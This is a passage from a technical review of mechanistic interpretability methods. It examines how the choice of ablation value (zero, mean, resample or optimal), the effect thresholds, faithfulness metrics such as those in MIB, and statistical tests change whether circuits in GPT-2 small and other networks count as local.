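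Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that they had barred from using the most obvious signal. About 30% of its successes on matching verbs to subjects showed signs of such dependence. These interventions replaced activations in the residual stream to change an answer, so the figures are not failure rates for out-of-circuit tests. The detector also caught at most 2.6% of cases in which a planted pathway kept every neuron within its own range and only the combination was unusual.

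Unusual combinations are also a problem for the reply if we take it to rule out every state that doesn't occur naturally. Grant and colleagues show that mixing two normal states can produce an abnormal one. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius *r* around zero. Both (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) lie on its edge, but combining the first value of one with the second value of the other gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from zero and so outside the circle, even though each value is normal on its own. The "normal" interventions in the XOR network can have the same problem, because the author defined normal values separately for each neuron. Swapping a whole environment, which is the main evidence for #34, can have it too. Refusing all evidence from unnatural states would mean giving up most intervention tests, including the ones that support circuits.

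Grant and colleagues conclude that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. That seems right here too. The extreme-value failure refutes the claim that outside neurons can't affect the answer under any intervention. It doesn't refute a locality claim restricted to normal values, where both leading circuits passed.

The restricted claim may be enough to explain or predict ordinary behaviour, provided the range of inputs is stated. *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* describes this kind of limited goal, such as an edit that removes an unwanted behaviour on a specified domain without causing damage elsewhere in that domain. The circuit may not hold outside that domain. Anyone who uses it to monitor a model would also have to check that activations outside the circuit remain within the range the tests covered.

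The leaky boundary matters more to someone who plans to intervene on the model. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15. If an engineer amplifies an outside component that strongly to change one behaviour, the circuit's behaviour may change too. An out-of-circuit test with large values is a reasonable way to check for this, but a pass would cover only the inputs tested. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, the same intervention changes the answer in one context but not in another.

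A compromise is to test outside components only with values that some input could produce. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for a continuous range of inputs around a given input. In a tanh network, such a test would exclude activations beyond ±1, but it could include values that the four exact inputs never produced.

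## Does the answer depend on what replaces the outside components?

Every out-of-circuit test replaces an outside component's normal output with another value, and a circuit can pass with one value and fail with another. The toy XOR circuits failed only when outside neurons took extreme values, but in larger networks, switching between ordinary values can change the result.

### What each value keeps and removes

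Suppose an outside attention head's output on an input *x* is

$$a(x)=c+v(x)$$

where *c* is the same for every prompt in the dataset and *v*(*x*) varies from prompt to prompt and averages to zero. In the IOI task, *c* might encode that a name comes next, and *v*(*x*) which names the sentence contains. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation only *v*(*x*), while resample ablation replaces *v*(*x*) with *v*(*x′*), so the head now carries names from another sentence.

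| Replacement | What stays | What goes | Locality claim under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Everything, including constant contributions | The circuit works when outside components contribute nothing |
| Mean | Whatever is constant across the dataset | Whatever varies | The circuit works when outside components stay at their average for such prompts |
| Resample | Whatever the two inputs share | Whatever differs, with the other input's information in its place | The circuit works while outside components respond to a different input |

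For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who take the output of a name as given and want to study how the model picks the right one.

Resampling can change a model's answer when mean ablation doesn't. Suppose a model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is *b* + 2*a*, where *b* is in the circuit and *a* is outside it. Both are 1 when "Mary" is right and −1 when "John" is, and the two answers are equally common. On a "Mary" prompt the preference is 3. Mean ablation sets *a* to its average, 0, which leaves a preference of 1, so the model still chooses "Mary". Resampling from a "John" prompt sets *a* to −1, which makes the preference −1, so the model chooses "John". In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call removing information "deletion"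 and inserting misleading information "spoofing".

Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern in a proposed circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they instead resampled the whole model's activations from another prompt, accuracy was 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. Accuracy was also 0% when they kept the circuit intact and resampled everything else, though the circuit's discoverers were looking for where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed to find a full circuit.

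However, replacing a component with its mean can sometimes change the output more than resampling does. Suppose *a* is again 1 or −1 and a later component outputs *a*². Resampling never changes this output, but the mean, 0, changes it from 1 to 0. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests its circuits with means and describes this as strictly weaker than requiring that any value from pretraining could replace the component's value. That is true of *b* + 2*a* but not of *a*², because there the mean is a value that the component never takes. The paper accepts some loss of rigour because the requirement to accept any pretraining value was much harder to meet in its early experiments.

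### The 87% score under other procedures

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment. The last column gives the choices that produced the IOI circuit's score of 87%.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons, features | Heads |
| What to overwrite | A part's whole output (a node), a single connection (an edge), or a path from input to output (a branch) | Nodes |
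| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, resample | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Noise a clean run, or denoise a corrupted one | Noise a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or its complement | The complement |

They then varied several of these choices while keeping the circuit the same. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. A node test removes the outside heads but leaves every connection between the circuit's own heads, including connections that the circuit omits, such as one running directly from the previous token heads to the name movers. An edge test also cuts these omitted connections. When they ablated edges at specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%, which means that the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. This result counts against the circuit,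 because under the definition of locality used here, a score of 130% is as much of a failure as 70%. The edge test is also the one that best represents the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who specified the circuit as a set of edges.

Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position consistently gave lower scores than ablating only at specific positions.

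Seemingly minor details of the dataset also affected the score. Sentences that introduce the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to") scored higher than sentences that introduce it second. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the means. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. An average over so few sentences probably still reflects particular names, so using it would be a little like resampling.

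The way of averaging makes a difference as well. Let *d*<sub>C</sub>(*x*) be the circuit's logit difference on a prompt and *d*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) the full model's. Wang and colleagues averaged each over all prompts and then divided. One can also divide for each prompt and then average:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M(x)]}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_C(x)}{d_M(x)}\right]$$

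For example, suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first method gives 4/4.5, or 89%. The second averages 75% and 200%, which gives 138%. The second method also gave substantially higher percentages on the real IOI data.

Scores for individual prompts varied widely. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as large as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model barely prefers either name. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit "recovers" 20,000%. The extreme figures are partly an artefact of dividing by small numbers, but the spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss. Miller and colleagues argue that an ideal circuit should match the model on each prompt, because very high and very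 low scores can cancel out in an average. They recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

They found similar problems in a circuit for completing Python docstrings (the descriptions that programmers attach to functions) in a four-layer model without MLP layers. When they ablated edges, the circuit scored much better with means than with resampling. Its score fell when they restricted it to its specified token positions, which suggests that the model does significant computation at other positions.

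### A connection that matters only under zero ablation

GPT-2 small may still have a single correct circuit that some procedures measure badly. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on a network whose algorithm they knew exactly, because a tool called Tracr had compiled the network from a short program, without any training.

The program, X-Proportion, reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For "y x z x w", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The computation uses only one MLP layer and one attention head. Roughly, the MLP layer marks each "x", and the head averages those marks over the positions up to the current one. To do this, the head needs the position of each character, which it gets through an edge directly from the input. The model uses only the position information from this edge.

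Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Zero ablation deletes the positions, so the head no longer has information about which characters came earlier, and the edge has to be included. Resampling from "z w w y x" changes the characters but not the position information, so the output stays the same and the edge can be left out.

Neither answer is wrong, because the edge belongs in the circuit if working out positions is part of the task, but not if the task is only to count x's given their positions. The ACDC paper overlooked this distinction. It took the zero-ablation circuit as the truth but evaluated three search methods that use or approximate resampling, and none of them fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference to the resampling circuit and adapted two of the methods to work with edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

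### Zero ablation can make a circuit look better

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that zero ablation was an easier test to pass than resampling, even though it removes more. When the experimenters kept only the circuit and replaced everything else with zeros, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases, compared with 3% when they resampled. The paper attributes this to the fact that most of what a model writes into the residual stream at a given position lowers the logit of the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing the outside components also removes this effect, so the predicted token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

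This is the same cancellation problem, and the replacement value makes it worse. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In Llama-3B, one comparison set of heads preserved accuracy well on its own, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests redundancy and the removal of interfering heads as possible explanations. A high score under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence for a circuit unless removing the circuit also destroys the behaviour.

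### When the replacement carries the answer

A replacement value can also help a circuit by supplying the information that the circuit is supposed to compute. The clearest example comes from *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), which studied flyvis, a network that models fly vision. Its wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in the fruit fly's brain. The network has 64 cell types and was trained to estimate motion in video. A decoder reads the activity of some cell types and outputs the direction and speed of motion. Dhawan intervened on 604 classes of connection, each covering all connections from one cell type to another.

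Dhawan asked how many connections are enough to reproduce the full model's output. He tested sets of connections on eight clips of moving stripes and required each set to pass on at least six. A set passed on a clip if, with all other connections ablated, the decoded direction was within 45° of the full model's, the speed signal was between half and twice the full model's, and overall activity stayed within bounds. He used a greedy search that added connections one at a time, in ten trained versions of the model.

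No set of up to 60 connections passed in any of the ten models when the other connections were replaced with zeros. Keeping the connections with the largest individual effects worked only with very large sets, with a median size of 320 out of 604 connections.

Dhawan then replaced each ablated connection's current with that current's average over time in the full model's run on the same clip. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases (ten models, with two stimuli for ranking connections), with a median of only 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those 16 sets contained a path from a photoreceptor, where light enters the model, to a cell type that the decoder reads. The connections in the other 13 sets could not have carried the stimulus to the output.

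The information came from the replacement values. Suppose a connection's current averages 3 when the stripes move right and 1 when they move left. Holding the current at its average for each clip removes its changes over time, but the decoder can still tell the directions apart because the current is 3 in one clip and 1 in the other. Together, hundreds of ablated connections can supply most of the information the decoder needs, so the hypothesised circuit has to add very little.

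Li and Janson distinguish between total and partial ablation. In total ablation, the replacement value is independent of the input under test, as with zero, a mean over the whole dataset, or a value from a randomly chosen input. In partial ablation, the value depends on the input, as a same-clip average does, so it may contain useful information about that input.

Partial ablation is common in language-model research because researchers deliberately match the corrupted prompt to the original. In the Greater-Than task, for instance, GPT-2 small has to complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The usual corrupted prompt changes 1812 to 1801, which keeps the century and the rest of the sentence but removes the lower limit on the answer. The mean activations in the original IOI test likewise preserve the template. This shared information is harmless as long as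 the circuit is not claimed to compute it. In flyvis, however, it included the direction of motion, which was the answer.

Dhawan's remedy is to average over other films. These held-out means came from six calibration films of motion in three directions, all different from the direction used to measure the effect of single connections. The choice of mean only moderately changed which connections ranked highest. About 16 of the 20 most influential connections were the same with held-out and same-clip means, depending on the behaviour measured. Effect sizes agreed less well, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.70.

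The disagreement was much larger between different kinds of replacement. Zero ablation, held-out means and currents from a different stimulus shared only five to seven of the top 20 connections on average, so researchers who each used a different one would classify many connections differently. The greedy searches covered only zeros and same-clip means, so a small set of connections might still pass with held-out means.

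### Choosing the least damaging constant

Li and Janson propose a way to avoid most spoofing. They replace a component with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x\mid do(A=a)),\,M(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *A* is the component and the loss 𝓛 measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. Because *a\** is the same for every input, it carries no information about a particular prompt. No total ablation can do less damage on average. A random replacement's average loss is the average of the losses from individual constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson conclude that any additional damage from zeros, means or resampling must be due to spoofing.

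That additional damage was large. For the median attention head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. Among circuits with 1,000 edges, the best under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. Many outside components may therefore look important mainly because the replacement value disrupts the rest of the network.

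Li and Janson also compared the hand-built IOI circuit with circuits found by automated search. Under the other replacements, the search found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the loss of the best circuit of the same size was only 29% lower. They see this as a point in favour of optimal ablation, since the hand-built circuit rests on a detailed understanding of the mechanism. But that circuit was itself found using particular ablations, so it isn't an independent standard.

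Optimal ablation also tests the weaker claim that the circuit works for at least one fixed setting of the outside components. The experimenter searches for that setting. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery, the search starts from the mean and adjusts each constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. Like a mean, the resulting constants can encode whatever all IOI sentences have in common, so a circuit can score well even if it depends on outside components for that information.

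Optimisation may bring another problem, because a search rewarded only for the right output is not penalised for using routes that the model never uses on normal inputs. Liu and Chen studied distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in activation space so that swapping values along it changes the model's answer. The search found and used the planted pathways in all four models that had them. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways if these drove neurons outside their usual range. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%. Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation, and its constants have a different purpose.

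The distance a replacement moves activations from normal doesn't by itself show whether the intervention has misled the experimenter, so choosing the replacement that stays closest to normal isn't a reliable safeguard. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention all move activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples are from one another. On the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen compared interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway with ones that succeeded properly. When they paired one of each at random, two standard distance measures gave the planted-pathway case the higher score only 21–46% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

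### Matching the procedure to the claim

Miller and colleagues advise researchers to describe their procedure exactly and to test a circuit in the form in which they state it. A circuit made of edges needs edge ablations, and one that specifies token positions needs ablations that distinguish between positions. This rules out some mismatches, including the one behind the 87% figure. It doesn't settle whether to use means or resampling, and they say there is often no clearly correct method. It also doesn't determine which dataset to use for the mean. For example, an average over IOI sentences preserves the expectation of a name, while an average over ordinary web text would mostly remove it.

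Some researchers keep the circuit fixed and vary the replacement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for fixed sets of heads, using removal and two directions of patching, and measures how the results vary. Li and Subramani repeated their main zero-ablation experiments using means over corrupted inputs as the replacement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places zero, mean and resample ablation on a single scale.

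Results don't always depend on the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they are to be backups in the IOI task. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97 whether the replacement was zeros, means, resampled values or random noise. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored lower and varied more, from 0.60 to 0.75.

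When different replacements give different results, the intended use of the circuit can sometimes determine which one to use. A circuit that will be extracted and run without the rest of the network needs to work with zeros, or with constants that can be stored alongside it. Monitoring a circuit in a working model instead requires knowing whether it still determines the behaviour while the outside components respond to varied prompts, so resampling from prompts the model is likely to receive is the more relevant test.

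## How large must an effect be before an outside component counts?

Overwriting almost any component of a trained network changes the output a little. So even after choosing a replacement value, researchers need an effect threshold, the ε in the locality claim.

### A fixed amount

ACDC, the search that starts at the output and works backwards, uses the simplest kind of threshold. Its current circuit *H* begins as the whole network *M*. At each step it tries removing an edge *e*, and the removal becomes permanent if

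$$D_{KL}(M\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D_{KL}(M\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another (0 if they are identical), and τ is the threshold.

The rule limits the increase in divergence from each removal but not the total, which could reach *m*τ after *m* removals. In one run on the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. If τ were 0.01, the rule would guarantee only that the final divergence is below about 320, which is far too loose to be useful. The actual divergence is much smaller because most removals barely change it, but finding it requires measuring the finished circuit.

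Whether an edge's effect is small also depends on which edges the search has already removed. If two edges are redundant, the search removes the first one it tests and keeps the other. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports one task where the order of the edges affected the results.

There is also no obvious value for τ. In two small networks compiled from known programs, ACDC found the right circuit at any threshold above zero when it patched with zeros, presumably because the unnecessary edges had no effect. In trained networks, the effects of necessary and unnecessary edges are rarely so clearly separated. In GPT-2 small, ACDC recovered the negative name mover heads only at very small thresholds. It didn't recover them at all when it used the logit difference instead of the divergence, because removing a head that lowers the right name's logit looks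 like an improvement on that metric.

Researchers try many thresholds and pick one that keeps the circuit reasonably small and faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) selects a separate threshold τ for each model and runs another sweep for a second task. This is sensible for finding circuits, but the effect a component can have and still count as "outside the circuit" then differs between models.

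### A share of the behaviour

A change of 0.1 logits is about 3% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI, but it would be half of a logit difference of only 0.2. Many researchers therefore set the threshold as a percentage. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces circuits for the distinction between living and non-living things in four models, from GPT-2 to two with about four billion parameters. It adds progressively more of the top-ranked edges and records when the circuit first reaches 85% faithfulness.

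The IOI circuit accounts for 87% of the behaviour, so it passes a cut-off of 85% but would fail one of 90%. Neither cut-off is based on a property of the network, and the 85% cut-off still allows outside components to account for up to 15% of the behaviour.

The percentage also depends on what counts as 0%. *MIB*, the circuit-discovery benchmark, defines faithfulness as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

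where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the ablated values come from sentences where the other name is right, so that *m*(∅) is −3.56 when *m*(*M*) is 3.56. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 then scores 6.66/7.12, or 94%. If the fully ablated model has no preference, the same circuit scores 87%. The shortfall is 0.46 logits in both cases, so a report that gives only the percentage leaves out something the reader needs.

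### Scores over many circuit sizes

*MIB* avoids a single cut-off because its purpose is to compare search methods, and the comparison shouldn't depend on where each one happens to stop. For each method it builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measures faithfulness at each. Let *C<sub>k</sub>* be the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the edges. The two metrics are

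$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. A higher value means that the method finds circuits that do the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and its best value is 0. If faithfulness were 80% over half the range and 120% over the other half, the average would be 100%, which looks perfect, but CMD would be 0.2. CMD is more relevant to locality because it counts outside components that hold the behaviour back as well as those that support it.

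On IOI in GPT-2 small, several methods had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for randomly ranked edges. These scores are less decisive than they look because the integral gives little weight to small circuits. Circuits with less than 2% of the edges take up only 2% of the range, while those with more than 50% take up half of it. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more, its CMD would still be about 0.03 when the measured points are joined by straight lines, as in *MIB*. The random score of 0.75 would result if faithfulness were zero up to half the edges and then rose in a straight line to 1.

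Most proposed circuits are at the small end of the size range. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the hand-built IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the model's total. In *MIB*, the best method on average was a version of EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect. But in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. The weighting may help explain this apparent conflict, but the tasks and models also differ.

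Neither metric determines whether a particular circuit is local. Anyone claiming locality still has to choose a point on the curve and decide whether the remaining gap matters.

### Better than a random circuit

Another approach is to compare a circuit with random sets of edges. When the animacy circuits were just large enough to reach 85% faithfulness, random sets of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower, so they recovered essentially nothing. Removing the random sets also did no damage comparable to removing the circuits.

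The result can depend on how the experimenter ablates the components outside the circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies heads that let a Qwen model learn labels from examples in its prompt. With one choice of replacement values, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads of the same size, or than keeping no heads at all. With means over a matched set of prompts, the circuit did better. Under resampling, the final circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, while a random set did far worse. Although that circuit beats the random control, the heads outside it clearly matter, because replacing them changes the model's performance.

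Selection can also inflate an effect. Heads picked as the best of hundreds on one set of prompts will look better than random heads partly by luck if they are scored on the same prompts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* selects its heads on one draw of prompts and tests them on another, against random heads from the same layers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* instead repeats the whole selection procedure with the labels exchanged within pairs of prompts, to estimate how good the selected heads would look if the labels made no difference. Beating that estimate doesn't show that no other heads could do the same job.

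### Six circuits and five tests

Shi and colleagues turned these comparisons into formal hypothesis tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two are in networks compiled from programs, one that computes the share of x's in a string and one that reverses a sequence. The other four are the induction circuit in a two-layer network, the docstring circuit in a four-layer network, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small.

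Their three strict tests assume that the circuit is ideal, and the circuit passes unless the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model. If the two are equivalent, each should come out ahead about half the time, so the null hypothesis is

$$\Big|\,P\big(s(C(x))>s(M(x))\big)-\tfrac12\,\Big|<0.1$$

The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether, across inputs, the remaining components' scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores. If they are related, the remaining components still carry some task-relevant information.

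Shi and colleagues' minimality test checks whether any edge in the circuit is unnecessary. They add a random path from input to output, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. An original edge is unnecessary if the data rule out the possibility that removing it changes the score more than 90% of those removals did.

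| Circuit | Inputs where the circuit outscored the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x's (compiled) | Identical scores | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversal (compiled) | Identical scores | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass (*p* = 0.67) | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail (*p* = 0.01) | unclear |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail (*p* = 0.01) | fail |
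| Greater-Than | 7% | fail | fail (*p* < 0.001) | fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text describes that circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random ones.

No circuit that researchers found in a trained network passed all three tests, but the failures are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the effects. The equivalence test doesn't measure the size of a difference. A circuit that scored 0.001 logits below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 2 logits above the model on half the prompts and 2 below on the rest would pass. The independence test can also miss a large effect. If the outside components could give the right answer by the same margin on every prompt, their scores wouldn't vary with the model's, and the circuit would pass even though those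 components could replace it completely.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the minimality test could provide a principled value for ACDC's threshold, because the added edges show the typical effect of an irrelevant edge. Using this as a threshold for locality would be circular, though, because the added edges come from outside the circuit and the test assumes that they are unnecessary. If many outside edges had moderate effects, the test would treat a moderate effect as no effect. In the docstring network, the added edges had effects close to zero, so even a very small effect could stand out. Shi and colleagues could still remove a few of that circuit's edges without affecting its faithfulness. They could remove about 20% of the edges for IOI and about half for Greater-Than.

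The other two tests are more flexible. They compare the circuit with random circuits, and here a pass requires positive evidence. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, it isn't enough to be more faithful than 90 of them, because a circuit that truly beats exactly 90% would reach that number more than half the time. At the 5% level, the required number is the smallest *w* for which

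$$\sum_{k=w}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{100-k}\le 0.05$$

The sum is 0.058 for *w* = 95 and 0.024 for *w* = 96, so the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 random circuits.

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, while the induction and docstring circuits passed against ones with 30%. But even a large random circuit can easily lack something essential. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with probability 0.9, it keeps all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues build their random circuits from whole paths, so the exact probability in their test is different. Beating random circuits shows that a hypothesised circuit is not an arbitrary set of edges, but it doesn't put a limit on how much the outside components could contribute.

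The partial-necessity test compares the damage from knocking out the circuit with that from knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained networks passed when the random circuits were drawn only from edges outside the circuit. When the random circuits could include any of the model's edges, the docstring circuit failed.

Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger and found that, for IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the whole model did less harm than knocking out the circuit. This happened with token-replacement patching (resample ablation from a matched corrupted sentence) but not with zero ablation.

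A likely explanation for IOI is that knocking out the whole model this way produces its output on the corrupted sentence. That sentence contains different names, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should be near zero. Knocking out only the circuit leaves the outside components processing the original sentence, and they may push the output towards the wrong name. A logit difference of −0.5, for example, would be further from the original 3.56 than zero is. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone can't establish the quality of a circuit.

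### When a test finds no effect

A circuit passes the strict tests if Shi and colleagues fail to find evidence against it, so a pass is easier to get with less data. With only a handful of prompts, nearly any circuit would pass the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. The induction circuit's pass on independence may be a missed failure, as its dataset has just 40 text sequences.

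The same problem arises whenever someone ablates an outside component, finds no statistically significant change, and concludes that the component doesn't matter. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) comes close to doing this. It ablates features that seem to detect ungrammatical sentences. To show that this doesn't affect the model's behaviour on grammatical sentences, it requires that the effect not differ significantly from that of ablating random features. It also requires the effect to stay within a small tolerance, which is much better evidence if the data are precise enough to show that it does.

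The repair is to reverse the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, ε, and then requires the data to rule out anything that large. If *d̄* is the average change over *n* prompts and *s* is its standard deviation, the component passes when

$$\bar d+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}<\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar d-t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}>-\varepsilon$$

with *t* about 1.65 for one-sided 95% bounds. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, but it is a different procedure from the one that Shi and colleagues gave that name.

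Suppose, using invented numbers, that ablating a component changes the logit difference by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and that the limit is 0.10.

| Prompts | Standard error | Ordinary test for any effect | Upper 95% bound | Conclusion at a limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.021 | Significant (*p* ≈ 0.02) | about 0.085 | The component passes |
| 50 | 0.042 | Not significant (*p* ≈ 0.24) | about 0.12 | Nothing can be concluded |

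Relying on the ordinary test would lead to the wrong conclusion both times. It detects an effect with 200 prompts, but that effect is too small to matter. When it detects no effect with 50 prompts, the data are still compatible with an effect above the limit. About 100 prompts would be enough for the component to pass if the average and standard deviation stayed the same.

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) uses this kind of test to compare how accurately three methods reconstruct a model's activations. It shows that every 90% confidence interval lies within its chosen limits of ±0.001. A 90% interval is right here because it leaves 5% for each of the two bounds.

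Statistics can't determine what the limit should be. For IOI, a change of 0.10 moves the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 35 to 1 to about 32 to 1, which hardly matters to someone explaining how the model chooses a name. Someone comparing two nearly equal circuits might care about much smaller changes. In either case, researchers should choose the limit before seeing the results, because afterwards it's easy to find one that a favourite circuit passes.

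A researcher who doesn't want to impose a limit can report the smallest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of whether language models can report on their own computation. Guessing would score 0.5 on its measure of success. With more than 11,000 trials, even a trivial difference from 0.5 would be statistically significant, so the paper calculates the smallest margin around 0.5 that the data support. A study of an outside component could similarly report a bound on the component's effect, such as 0.085, which readers could compare with whatever limit suits their purpose.

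### A bound on what a search has missed

The number of components makes this harder. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching each one takes a separate run of the model, so testing them all is infeasible.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, study a faster method called attribution patching. It estimates the effect of patching a component *n* by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output score 𝓛 changes with that activation:

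$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x^{\text{corrupted}})-n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial n}$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component using two forward passes and one backward pass. But the estimate can be close to zero for a component with a large effect. This can happen when an attention weight is near its maximum, where the gradient is almost zero, or when the component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers cancel out. An improved version, AtP\*, corrects many of these errors but not all.

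Kramár and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the effect of any component their ranking could have missed. They set aside the top-ranked components (1,024 in their examples) and patch many random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates the component's own effect, because the other components should be about equally common in both groups.

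They then test the hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least θ. The test statistic is

$$t_n=\frac{\theta-|\bar i_+-\bar i_-|}{s_n}$$

where *ī*<sub>+</sub> and *ī*<sub>−</sub> are the two averages and *s<sub>n</sub>* is the standard error of their difference. A large value is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. To cover all the remaining components, they take the largest *p*-value among them. Finally, they look for the lowest θ that the data still rule out at the chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

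This reverses the burden of proof in the same way, and someone could apply it directly to a locality claim by running it on all components outside a circuit. In one of the two examples that Kramár and colleagues plot, the bound fell fairly quickly to the largest effect that AtP\* had missed. In the other, AtP\* had missed no large effects, and the bound kept falling as they added samples.

The method relies on effects being roughly additive, so that the effect of patching a set is about the sum of the effects of patching its members. If a subset includes each component with probability *p*, and σ is the extra effect of patching a particular pair together, the estimate for a component is off by *p* times the sum of its σ values. Suppose two outside components have no effect separately and an effect of 1 together. At *p* = 0.01, each will have an estimated effect of about 0.01, which is close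 to its separate effect of 0 but far below the pair's joint effect of 1. Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and say that they can't rule out different behaviour in larger ones.

### Testing many components

Taking the largest *p*-value may look careless to anyone used to correcting for multiple tests. Whether a correction is needed depends on the claim.

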